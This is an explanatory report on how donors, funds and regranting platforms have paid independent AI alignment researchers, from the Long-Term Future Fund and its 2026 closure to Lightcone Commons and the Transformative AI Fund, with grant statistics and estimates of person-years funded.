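# Philanthropic funding of independent AI alignment researchers

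## What is an independent alignment researcher, and what does a grant pay for?

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially as the systems grow more capable. Most professional alignment researchers work for an AI company, a university or a nonprofit institute. Since the late 2010s, donors have also paid individuals to do this research independently, typically for a few months to a year at a time. For most of that period, individuals usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that started in 2017 and specialized in small grants. Its managers announced in August 2026 that they would close it, and it no longer takes applications, according to *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* from EA Funds, the organization that housed it. EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. Individuals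 can apply to the new fund too, and most of its grants are expected to be below $150,000.

An independent researcher does research, full-time or part-time, without being employed or supervised by a laboratory, university or nonprofit. Unlike an employed researcher, they start without a salary, a manager who can stop a bad project, an agenda that someone else has already argued for, or colleagues in the same building, and they have to find substitutes or do without.

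Researchers are independent to different degrees. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) separates a narrow sense of "independent", which is being self-employed, from a broad sense that also includes having no template to follow, so that the researcher decides what to work on and why it matters. Someone who lives on a grant but takes direction from a mentor is independent only in the narrow sense. The term fits part-time researchers even less well. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* (2024), a set of fictionalized borderline applications, includes one from an industry employee who wanted $6,000 to work on alignment at weekends.

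### John Wentworth's grant

Wentworth was independent in both senses, and newcomers often read his account of the job. He was a 29-year-old former data scientist who expected to make about $90,000 in 2021. He set his own agenda. Each grant application took about a day to write, and decisions came back in about a month. He published most of his work on LessWrong, a forum where anyone could comment on it.

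Wentworth explained that his application took one day only because he had already spent a long time reading, working out a strategy and defending it in public posts. He left his job in late 2018, tried several things, and did not receive his first grant until late 2019. He guessed that someone with the same background who knew from the start what they wanted would need a few months.

In spring 2021 the LTFF gave him $35,000 to build tools for testing what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself, and that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. It also predicts that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same concepts.

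Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that introduced the project, illustrates the first half with balls bouncing around in a box. Chaos soon wipes out any usable information about each ball's position and speed. Only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box survive, and physicists use those numbers to describe a gas. This matters for alignment because people care about trees and other people, not about the positions of particles. If an AI system forms the same concept of a person that people have, rather than dividing up the world in some alien way, its designers can use that concept to specify what it should protect.

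Nobody had the tools to check this in 2021. Wentworth planned to simulate realistic systems in low-level detail, compute which information survives at a distance, train models in the same simulated environments, and check whether the models had learned the same summaries. If that went well, he hoped to prove theorems about which systems learn which concepts. His long-term goal was a general instrument, like a thermometer for abstractions, that he could use on the real world. He planned to spend at least six months on the project. Five years later, the research agenda is still active but small. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of alignment work, gives its size as one to ten full-time researchers, including Wentworth.

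This was an unusually successful case. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, four of the six fund managers gave the application the maximum score, one scored it lower and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project exciting and expected a test of the hypothesis to reveal a lot about how AI models use abstractions. He did not expect it to change his mind much about Wentworth's bolder idea that models might pick up human concepts so readily that they would turn out aligned by default. He would have backed Wentworth anyway, because he thought researchers who had already done good work deserved "a sort of tenure" to pursue ideas other people doubted. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, also wanted the work to continue. By the end of the year, the fund had recommended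 another $50,000 for Wentworth to spend six months on whatever research he thought best, and $45,000 for an apprentice to work with him (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*).

Few applicants start with anything like that. Wentworth was also openly recruiting, and the post ends by urging technically skilled readers to apply. The post is best read as a description of the job when it goes well.

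### Four uses of a grant

"A grant to do alignment research" covers at least four different purchases.

A grant for a person's own agenda pays for their time and lets them choose the direction. Wentworth's $50,000 grant is a pure example. His earlier $35,000 grant was closer to one for a defined project, where the funder knows roughly what the work should produce, such as a tool, a paper, or a series of explanatory posts. An upskilling grant pays for months of study meant to prepare the recipient for a job at an organization or support from another funder. Bridge funding covers living costs in a gap, usually before a job starts, so that someone already committed to the field does not have to leave it to pay the rent.

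The table gives two grants of each kind from the list that Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published in *April 2023*. The list covers the LTFF's decisions from January 2022 to April 2023. Some recipients worked on AI governance, which the fund supported on the same terms. The last column is calculated by division.

| Use | What the grant paid for | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own agenda | 12 months of alignment research | $96,000 | $8,000 a month |
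| Own agenda | 6 months of research on formal alignment and theory of agency | $30,000 | $5,000 a month |
| Defined project | 6 weeks to write posts explaining a mathematical theory of learning to computer scientists | $8,000 | about $5,800 a month |
| Defined project | 40 hours to finish a paper on governing AI through computing power | $1,200 | $30 an hour |
| Upskilling | 1 year of study in technical alignment | $96,000 | $8,000 a month |
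| Upskilling | 3 months for a mathematician moving into AI safety | $5,300 | about $1,800 a month |
| Bridging | 2 months of living expenses before a job at a US think tank | $12,000 | $6,000 a month |
| Bridging | 2 months to complete a governance report, with bridge funding | $11,560 | about $5,800 a month |

How much a grant paid depended much more on the person than on what the money was for. A year of study could cost exactly as much as a year of research, and one upskilling grant could pay more than four times as much per month as another.

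Many grants mix these uses. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Adam Shimi, who had a new doctorate in the theory of distributed computing, $60,000 for a year. The grant paid for research on a formal definition of goal-directedness and for his move into a new field, which is closer to upskilling. It was also a bridge, because he wanted a job at an organization and was struggling to find one during the pandemic. According to the LTFF's explanation at the time, Adam Gleave, the manager who recommended the grant, counted the job search in its favor, along with the hour a week of informal mentorship from Hubinger. Later that year Shimi needed a $17,355 top-up because money was tight.

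Mixing these purposes makes a grant hard to judge afterwards. If someone in Shimi's position publishes little and then gets a good job, the grant has failed as research funding but worked as a bridge to employment. If the application named only one purpose, the grant will look better or worse than it was.

### Stipends, and why one person is cheap

The money is usually a stipend, which covers living costs while the person works without an employment contract. For new and unproven grantees, the LTFF's managers commonly started from about 70% of what the person would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to live. If the applicant had asked for an amount close to that figure, the managers paid it. If not, they considered adjusting the amount, more readily down than up. Bergal and colleagues explained that people should be able to switch to alignment without a huge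 sacrifice, but that the pay should not attract those who simply want money with little supervision.

A stipend is worth less than a salary of the same size. The LTFF did not provide health insurance, an office or operations support. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, thought self-employed people should get roughly 20–40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Suppose someone who could earn $150,000 in industry receives 70% of that, $105,000, with no such allowance added. By his estimate, this is equivalent to an employee's salary of $75,000 to $87,500, which is about 40–50% below the industry salary rather than 30%.

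This largely explains why a person can cost less to fund than an institution. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant from March 2022 to March 2023 was $34,600, according to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). One of the hypothetical grants its managers wrote as representative examples for donors was $55,000 for a year of research by a computer science PhD in a cheap city. In roughly the same period, the fund paid $195,000 for the first year of a new research organization and $401,537 toward salaries and overheads at an academic governance group. Those larger grants paid for more than one person's work, so they don't give a price per researcher, but they do show the size of the smallest sensible bet on an organization. A funder can try out one person for six months without paying for a lease, a manager or an operations team, and can then stop.

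Some of that saving is real, because a theorist with a laptop may not need an office and can live somewhere inexpensive. The rest comes from shifting expenses and work to the researcher, who still needs insurance and has to do the accounts. Small grants also take a lot of evaluators' time per dollar, which EA Funds gives as one reason large funders seldom make them.

### Fiscal sponsors and regrantors

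Many foundations and donor-advised funds can give only to registered charities, so they cannot pay an independent researcher directly. The standard solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the money for a person or project without charitable status. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) organizes grant recommendations for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, but does not pay out grants itself. It will recommend funding for an independent researcher only if they have an agreement with a sponsor before they apply.

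Sponsors charge a fee for this. Ashgro, a charity that sponsors AI safety projects, typically takes 5–10% of a project's revenue and handles the accounting, legal work and tax compliance, according to its *FAQs*. It lists an independent technical researcher with a grant as a strong candidate. The project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee, so a researcher can formally have an employer without anyone directing the research. Other sponsors have spending minimums that are too high for one person. Convergence Analysis charges about 7%, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, but requires spending of at least $100,000 a year, more than Wentworth made in 2021.

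A large part of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) appeal was that it could pay individuals directly, but doing so caused problems. Its managers passed Wentworth's $50,000 grant to a private donor because open-ended research might stray outside what a charity may fund. Giving a researcher more freedom made it harder to show in advance that the money would serve a charitable purpose. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) lists grants to individuals among the legally complex kinds that took up disproportionate time, which was one of the stated reasons the managers left.

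A regrantor receives a budget from a donor or platform and awards grants from it on their own judgment. The funding website Manifund uses regrantors. An applicant needs to convince only one regrantor, whereas a fund like the LTFF averaged several managers' scores.

### Why solo work seemed possible

In most sciences, paying a lone newcomer to work on the central problem would sound odd. Wentworth argued that alignment was different because it had no paradigm, meaning no shared account of what the problems are and which methods count as progress. Because alignment was largely about technology that did not exist yet, finding the right way to frame the problem was a central part of the work, and people already committed to an established researcher's framing were badly placed to find a new one. He compared alignment to optics before Newton, when, according to the historian of science Thomas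 Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to rely on.

Conceptual research, which develops theory and arguments, needs time, reading and somewhere to publish, and LessWrong let people publish for free. An outsider might even have an advantage. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and advised newcomers to use whatever they knew that others in the field did not. Universities also left some questions unstudied. In 2021 the LTFF gave Tegan McCaslin $80,401 for independent research on AI forecasting, including comparisons of biological evolution with machine learning. Fund manager Daniel Eth thought many academics would dismiss such work as too speculative.

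The argument shows that the field needed people who were not committed to existing agendas, but not that those people had to work alone. Wentworth conceded that academics often have room to aim most of their research at alignment without leaving their posts. The lack of a paradigm also makes working alone harder, because a researcher has no settled methods to check the work against. The main check is then other people's judgment, and Wentworth warned that getting their attention would take a great deal of explaining. Gleave, who awarded grants from the same fund, set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation.

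Money mattered at least as much as the state of the theory. In 2021 Hubinger did not think AI safety was very short of funding, and Wentworth wrote that the field's main grantmaker was complaining of having too few good projects to fund.

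## Who has paid independent alignment researchers?

The donors Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, come up repeatedly in the history of this funding. Both usually leave the choice of individual researchers to funds, platforms and advisers. These differ in who makes the decision, whether an individual can apply, and how the money legally reaches someone who isn't a charity.

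### Early support

The first large grant program for AI safety mostly funded projects at universities and research institutes rather than independent researchers. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave about $7 million to 37 projects. Most of the money came from Elon Musk.

Two smaller private efforts were more useful to people working alone. In late 2017 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, helped launch the AI Alignment Prize, which rewarded work published online. Anyone could enter, but a prize doesn't cover living expenses while the work is being done. In 2018 Christiano also invited people who wanted to work on alignment, full-time or part-time, to ask him for funding. A private donor can give money to anyone without having to show that the gift serves a charitable purpose, but such an offer lasts only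 as long as one busy person has the time and money for it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund turns to individuals

In its first year, the LTFF had a single manager, Nick Beckstead of the foundation Open Philanthropy, and gave mostly to established organizations. A committee took over in late 2018, invited public applications and began to fund individuals with speculative projects. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019), the committee had taken applications for its next round, in early 2019, for about a month when it received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, so it reopened applications for another two weeks.

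The managers chose grants through independent votes and discussion, but formally they could only recommend them. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran EA Funds, then checked whether each grant fitted its charitable objectives. Individuals could apply without a fiscal sponsor because CEA already had charitable status and took on the legal work of passing donors' money to them.

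By 2022 the LTFF was making many grants, and Bergal and colleagues counted 327 paid out over the following 16 months. The legal work grew with the number of grants because CEA had to consider each small grant to an individual separately, while a foundation that gives $2 million to one institute has only one recipient to check.

### Tallinn's money: SFF and Lightspeed Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organized grant rounds since 2019, mainly for Tallinn. A small group of recommenders, rather than Tallinn himself, estimates how valuable each project would be at different levels of funding, and an algorithm turns their estimates into a list of grants. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in this way.

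Very little of this process suits a person working alone. Individuals need a fiscal sponsor before they apply, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not advise applicants on where else to look for money. A researcher can instead set up a company, which must already be incorporated, have its own bank account and normally be in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia. Companies elsewhere may face extra conditions, such as a stricter commitment to open-source development. The money may come as a grant or an investment, but an investment makes little sense for someone who plans to write theory posts and has nothing to sell. A few people working alone have still received funding. For example, the Dutch researcher Koen Holtman works through Holtman Systems Research, which has received money on SFF's recommendation.

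Another obstacle is that a full round takes six to eight months, about as long as many individual grants last. To provide money sooner, SFF offers speculation grants, which people chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can approve at any time. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. A speculation grant also guarantees a place in the next full round, and more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add an application without a speculation grant but rarely do, so in practice an applicant first has to convince someone who can approve these grants.

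In 2023 Tallinn was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a round that individuals could enter directly. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, and its head, the LTFF manager Oliver Habryka, organized the round. About five evaluators ranked the applications, and SFF's algorithm combined their rankings. Individuals did not need a sponsor in advance. If a successful applicant's grant had to go through a charity, Hack Club Bank acted as the fiscal sponsor.

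Habryka wanted to fix two problems he had seen in five years of grantmaking. Applications took too long to write and process, so someone with a small idea could wait months to find out whether they could try it. Donors also played what he called "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would pay first. Lightspeed's form was meant to take one or two hours, and applicants would wait up to 60 days for an answer, or up to 14 if they opted in to a faster process.

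About 600 applicants asked Lightspeed for roughly $150 million, far more than the $5 million it had announced. It ended up recommending $9.62 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included that amount in its own total for the second half of that year, so adding the two programs' totals counts the Lightspeed money twice.

### Regrantors

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made grants both directly and through a large number of regrantors. It kept the regrantors' names private, so researchers had to get noticed by one without knowing who the regrantors were. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

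Manifund, which started in 2023, made its regrantors' names public. Anyone can post a proposal on its site, and regrantors and other donors each decide whether to fund it, sometimes within days. Because Manifund is a registered charity, it can take a donor's money and pay an individual, provided the grant passes its own legal check.

People who took part in both systems still disagree about secrecy. In November 2026 Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, asked what Lightcone Commons could learn from 2022. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, replied that FTX's regrantors were kept private to avoid distorting relationships in the community, a reason he respected, but that secrecy may not have worked. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of one regrantor who funded people they found attractive. These secondhand stories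 name no one and can't show how often such things happened, but they describe a plausible weakness of secrecy. A regrantor's friends are much more likely than strangers to discover the role, so people who already have connections are the most likely to know whom to impress.

Publishing the names gives outsiders a better chance of finding the right person. It doesn't reduce favoritism by itself, but a public record of each grant makes favoritism easier to spot. Chen thought funders' larger errors in 2022 were failures to act rather than bad grants.

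### Career-transition funding

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It is by far the largest funder of AI safety. It finds most of its grantees through its own research, but individuals can apply to its career-transition program, which pays for graduate school, internships or independent study that prepares them to work on global catastrophic risks. Its staff normally decide on applications within six weeks.

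In the previous section's terms, this is an upskilling grant. It suits a software engineer who wants six months to learn the field and then find a job. The LTFF funded people like that too, but it also funded experienced researchers who wanted another year on their own agenda. Those researchers are a poor fit for an upskilling grant because they aren't in transition to anything.

### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

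Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gave several reasons for its closure when he announced it in August 2026. He spoke for himself and noted that other managers might disagree with parts of his account.

In 2017 the fund was one of the few grantmakers in AI safety. By 2026 other grantmakers had high-volume programs for technical research, career transitions, policy and field-building, and funders were working out how to distribute billions of dollars from employees of AI companies.

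Even with so much new money, Parikh doubted that evaluators' time was the main bottleneck. He thought the field had a greater need for people who notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them quickly. In his view, full-time grantmaking is bad training for this because it leaves little time for building organizations or doing technical work, and it is hard to back an unfashionable idea with conviction without years of experience in the area. The LTFF had therefore relied on part-time managers who spent most of their week on the kind of work they funded. Such managers always have other work to do, and by 2026 several had projects they considered more valuable than reading LTFF applications, including Habryka's new platform.

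Legal constraints also affected which grants Parikh would consider. Most LTFF grants fit easily within what CEA could do as a charity, but many of those he was most excited about were harder to make because they went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy or advocacy. These grants took up time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. Over the years, he wrote, "I found myself shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities."

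A charity can fund individuals. CEA did so for years, and according to the Long-Term Future Fund announcement, such grants remain within the scope of CEA's new fund, and CEA is trying to improve its procedures for them. Parikh called CEA's caution a reasonable trade and his own objection a matter of preference. It seems that grants to individuals take a charity more work to administer than their size suggests, and that the people doing that work no longer wanted to do it.

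Parikh decided against passing the LTFF's name to a new team because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and new managers would have started with a reputation they had not earned. Donors had also given on the understanding that the existing managers would choose the grants.

This reasoning shaped how the managers divided the remaining money, about $3.7 million. They kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons listed about $2 million from the LTFF, which would leave around $0.8 million for grants through the old process. The managers set aside the rest of the $3.7 million, about $0.9 million, as a seed grant for the Transformative AI Fund.

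Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators in that first round, so two LTFF managers were sending the fund's money to a platform that one of them ran. Lightcone waived its usual fees, which total 5% and would have been about $100,000, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter on the announcement supported the move but pointed out a bigger issue than fees: in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people deciding. Moving the money did not remove this problem, which the LTFF also had.

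### The Transformative AI Fund

Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the LTFF's successor at EA Funds full-time. He was hiring a program officer when the fund launched. Parikh advises the fund. Applications are always open, and applicants don't need an introduction. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, typical grants start at about $10,000, and few exceed $300,000. The fund covers technical safety and governance, and pays for training.

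EA Funds is relying on the full-time staffing model that Parikh had doubts about. It points to its Animal Welfare Fund, which grew after it gained a full-time head and a larger team. Parikh agreed that CEA's grantmaking benefits from dedicated staff, especially for getting through many small applications, but worried about the quality of judgment on unusual ideas. A full-time team should answer people faster, which matters a great deal to someone without a salary, but it may be less willing to fund a theorist whose work nobody on the team has the background to assess.

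The new fund's purpose has also shifted. EA Funds argues that a large amount of AI wealth will soon reach philanthropy and that the field has too few organizations to absorb it. It says that fellowships, courses and upskilling grants already develop people, but that much less exists to help them start something. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project runs. By this argument, individuals are worth funding largely as possible founders. Someone who wants to spend a year alone on a mathematical problem is still eligible, but isn't the focus of EA Funds' case to donors.

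The fund also started small, with a $0.9 million seed grant. That would cover six grants of $150,000 or ninety of $10,000, so the fund's importance to individuals depends on how much more it raises. EA Funds declined to promise response times at launch and warned that the first few months would be slow. It said it would publish a first report before the end of 2026, with breakdowns by cause and grant size, and asked people to judge the fund by its reports instead of its launch post.

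### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform is a larger and more permanent version of Lightspeed. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and donors decide how much of their money to distribute according to each evaluator's ranking. Donors can also choose projects themselves. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one would give a researcher up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

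On Lightcone Commons, nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to fund an individual with an odd idea, if donors have entrusted that evaluator with enough money, whereas at the LTFF a skeptical manager could pull down the average score. Habryka still has a lot of influence over who the evaluators are, because they need his personal invitation unless a donor brings them in. The first group included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

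Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh also manages, each offered about $2 million. Some donors have narrower interests. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* is a separate way to apply to a fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought, and applications made there also enter the main round.

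Individuals can apply without a sponsor, and Lightcone works out the legal form afterwards. If the work counts as charitable, Lightcone provides fiscal sponsorship. If it doesn't, a limited liability company can sign a contract with the recipient, using money from donors who are free to make non-charitable grants. SFF has the same main donor and uses essentially the same algorithm, but its applicants must find their own sponsor. For someone working alone, not having to find one may matter more than any difference in how evaluators choose. Lightcone's arrangement also helps with open-ended grants like Wentworth's, which the LTFF had to pass to a private donor.

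Waiting times are less certain. Applications for the first round closed on August 23, 2026, with recommendations due around October 23 and payment within another month. Later rounds were to follow every three months. A reader of the launch post calculated that some applicants would wait up to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that the average wait would be closer to two months once the platform was running, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average to two or three weeks. For comparison, the LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023 was 29 days.

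Lightcone Commons also has a faster route that works much like regranting. A donor can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person pays a researcher $10,000 and the same project is recommended for funding in the next round, the first $10,000 of that funding refills the budget, so the grantor can spend it on someone else. Habryka expected few of these grants in the first round but wanted most successful applicants to eventually receive part of their money within one or two weeks.

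Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them.

Where a researcher lives can still rule them out. Habryka warned at the launch that, in his experience, sending grants to Russia or India was close to impossible. An applicant in India suggested that Lightcone's company could hire researchers there under contract instead, because Indian law restricts foreign charitable contributions but exempts payment for services in the ordinary course of business. Habryka thought this might be much easier and promised to look into it. In November 2026, Lightcone Commons' *Apply* still stated that people in both countries were unlikely to receive a grant.

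## How many people have been funded, with how much and for how long?

No published source seems to count independent alignment researchers directly. The nearest attempts start from organizations, so they are likely to miss people who don't belong to one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organizations and estimates how many people at each work on technical AI safety, for a total of about 600 full-time equivalents. Very few of its entries are a single person. Issa Rice, the developer of AI Watch, a database of people in the field, notes that it covers the main organizations and that the missing people are mostly individual researchers.

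Grant records are a better starting point, although they list payments rather than people. Based on these records, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) seems to have been supporting about 50 people at a time in 2022 and early 2023, including those still training. It has probably supported between 150 and 300 people in total, but this estimate is much less certain.

### What the Long-Term Future Fund paid out

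The Long-Term Future Fund's managers published a report on each batch of grants. The table combines five of these reports: the one for early 2021; *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues); *Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues), which covers late 2021; the April 2023 list (Bergal and colleagues); and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The last row uses the lifetime totals that EA Funds gave when the fund closed. The means are calculated by division.

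| Period | Grants | Total | Mean grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to early 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | $61,000 |
| July 2021 | 18 | $0.98 million | $55,000 |
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16 million | $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36 million | $38,000 |
| All years, 2017 to August 2026 | over 820 | just under $35 million | about $43,000 |

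The five dated rows cover 547 grants and about $22 million. The other 270 or so grants, worth nearly $13 million, came before November 2020 or after March 2024.

Most of the giving in these rows happened in one burst. The fund made about 20 grants a month from January 2022 to April 2023, then about 13 a month over the next 11 months, when it was short of money.

The mean is a bad guide to what one researcher received. In late 2021, three grants accounted for 39% of the money: $305,000 for a summer fellowship program, $250,000 to hire a software developer for a professor's project, and $250,000 for an undergraduate degree in biology. Without them, the mean drops from $61,000 to $41,000. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, puts the median LTFF grant for AI safety at $25,000. The median is $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000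 for Open Philanthropy, both of which mostly fund organizations.

The LTFF also funded a lot of work outside alignment research. The same overview estimates that about half of the fund's money up to then had gone to AI safety, rising to two-thirds in 2023. Much of the rest went to work on pandemics, forecasting and community projects. Even the AI safety share includes conferences, doctorates and new organizations, so finding out what individuals received means going through the grants one at a time.

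### Counting the grants to individuals

The April 2023 list is the best one to count from because it gives an amount and a one-line summary for every public grant. The count here includes a grant if it met three conditions:

- It went to one person.
- It paid for that person's own research or study in technical AI safety.
- Its summary stated a length in weeks, months or years.

These figures exclude grants for degrees, AI governance, events, coaching and equipment. A grant counts as upskilling if its summary mentions study, new skills, a change of career or testing whether the work suits the person, even if it also mentions research. The remaining grants count as research.

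| | Research | Upskilling |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 37 | 28 |
| Total | $2.08 million | $0.85 million |
| Median grant | $35,000 | $22,000 |
| Smallest and largest | $7,645 and $220,000 | $1,000 and $110,000 |
| Median length | 6 months | 6 months |
| Median rate | about $6,700 a month | about $3,900 a month |

Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, one person received $70,000 to write an overview of alignment research "and begin contributing", which counts as research here but could easily count as upskilling. Reclassifying a few grants like that would change the medians by a few thousand dollars at most.

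Grants to researchers and to people in training were about the same length. Of the 65 grants, 23 ran for exactly six months and 15 for exactly a year. Nineteen were shorter than six months, and only three were longer than a year, so anyone whose research agenda needed several years had to keep applying. Logan Smith, who worked on methods for finding interpretable features inside language models, received $40,000 every six months for two years, according to Zhang and colleagues. This gave Smith a fairly stable income of $80,000 a year, but with no more than six months guaranteed at a time.

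Grant amounts varied far more than grant lengths. One anonymous researcher received $7,645 for a year's work on the assumptions behind alignment research, which can hardly have covered a year's living costs. Alexander Turner received $220,000 for a year's work on how training shapes an AI system's values. John Wentworth received $35,000 for his first project on natural abstractions, then $180,000 in September 2022 for another year of that work. Seven grants of $100,000 or more made up just over half of the research money in the count.

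Some of the larger grants also went to people who were not strictly independent. Vanessa Kosoy's $100,000 covered half of her stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half. The one-line summaries rarely show whether a recipient also had an employer or a university post, so the 37 research grants probably include a few more of these cases.

The count is too low in other ways. About 45 more grants in the list, worth roughly $1 million, look similar but have no stated length. They include $50,000 to Charlie Steiner for research on how AI systems could learn human values, and $1,400 for an online course in reinforcement learning. Six other grants, worth $533,000, went to teams of two to five people. The largest, $167,480, paid four people for six months to extend a method for detecting when a language model's output differs from what it internally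 represents as true. That is about $7,000 per person per month, close to the median for people working alone.

### From grants to person-years

Linchuan Zhang, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, argued in a late 2024 fundraising post for the fund that $1 million pays for roughly 10 person-years of full-time work, or $100,000 each. At that price, the fund's entire $35 million would have paid for about 350 person-years.

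Zhang's cost per person-year is a round number, and the 65 grants cost less. They totaled $2.92 million and covered 486 months, or about 40 person-years, at an average of $72,000 a year. Research cost about $84,000 a year and upskilling about $54,000. At the $72,000 rate, all the money the fund ever gave would have paid for about 485 person-years, so 350 isn't a strict upper limit. But some of the difference is probably not real, because a few grants paid for part-time work or only topped up another income, and counting their months as full-time understates the cost of a person-year.

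In practice, the total must be well below either number because so much of the money went elsewhere. The estimate for January 2022 to April 2023 goes as follows:

- The 65 grants with a stated length bought about 40 person-years.
- The 45 or so without one, at the same average price, bought about 14.
- The six team grants bought about 7.
- The fund also made 52 grants that it didn't describe publicly, worth $1.41 million. If these were divided among purposes like the public ones, they bought about 8 more.

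That makes roughly 70 person-years in 16 months, or about 50 people supported continuously. About 40% of the funded months in the 65-grant sample were for upskilling, so perhaps 30 of the 50 were doing research and 20 were mainly learning. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* cites an earlier estimate of about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research in 2022. The fund, which had a few part-time managers, was supporting a group about a sixth that size.

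Grants to individuals and small teams for this kind of work took about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, but only about a tenth in early 2021 (six grants worth $164,000) and about the same in late 2021. The early 2021 count used a similar rule but didn't require a stated grant length. If the share in the fund's other years was between a tenth and 40%, the fund has paid for roughly 100 to 200 person-years over its lifetime.

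The average award in 2022 and early 2023 was about $34,000 per person, with team grants divided among their members. At that size, the estimated lifetime funding would have covered about 220 to 420 individual awards, or about 160 to 300 people if the average recipient got 1.4 awards. The 1.4 is a guess, and the real number of people could easily be outside this range.

The FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy's career-transition program and private donors also funded individuals, so the total number of people who have lived on such grants is higher.

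### What regranting adds

Manifund's regrantors have given much smaller sums. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million by mid-2026. The grants went to only 201 projects because several regrantors can fund the same one. The research organization Forethought, for example, received $365,000 from five regrantors. The average was about $15,000 per grant and $25,000 per project.

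Manifund lists the 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, totaling about $2.0 million. The list gives each project's title but not the recipient, so any count of individuals has to be based on the titles.

Only 13 grants were fairly clearly for one person. Seven of these, totaling about $110,000, supported four people's work or careers. One person received $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety, and another received $20,000 in two installments from one regrantor for three months of work on software for testing AI models. The other six grants were mostly for travel or presenting a poster and totaled less than $6,000.

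Another 31 grants, totaling about $250,000, went to 23 technical projects that could each have been the work of one person or a small team. The largest were $41,000 for measuring AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks and $40,000 for a project on how an AI system represents the world. Most of the grants were under $10,000, which might pay for computing time or a couple of months' rent.

Even if every one of those projects was a person working alone, individuals received at most 44 of the 146 grants and about $370,000, less than a fifth of the money. At the LTFF's average cost per person-year, that would fund about five person-years. That share may not hold for the program's earlier years, because regrantors choose their own grants and the mix can change when a few of them leave. But the earlier grants would change the overall totals much only if regranting was very different before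 2025.

### Why the records miscount people

The LTFF's reports use "grants" and "grantees" interchangeably. The April 2023 report gives 327 as the number of each, which can't be right because some people appear in it more than once. It lists Maximilian Kaufmann for $7,000 in April 2022 and $20,000 that November, and Max Kaufmann for $45,000 the following March. This is almost certainly one early-career researcher with three grants, but a program that matched names exactly would count two people.

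Repeat grants are even more common across years. Turner had five grants between 2020 and 2023, totaling about $427,000, although one was shared with a team. Counting each grant as a new researcher therefore exaggerates how many people the fund brought in and hides how much the fund relied on repeat grantees.

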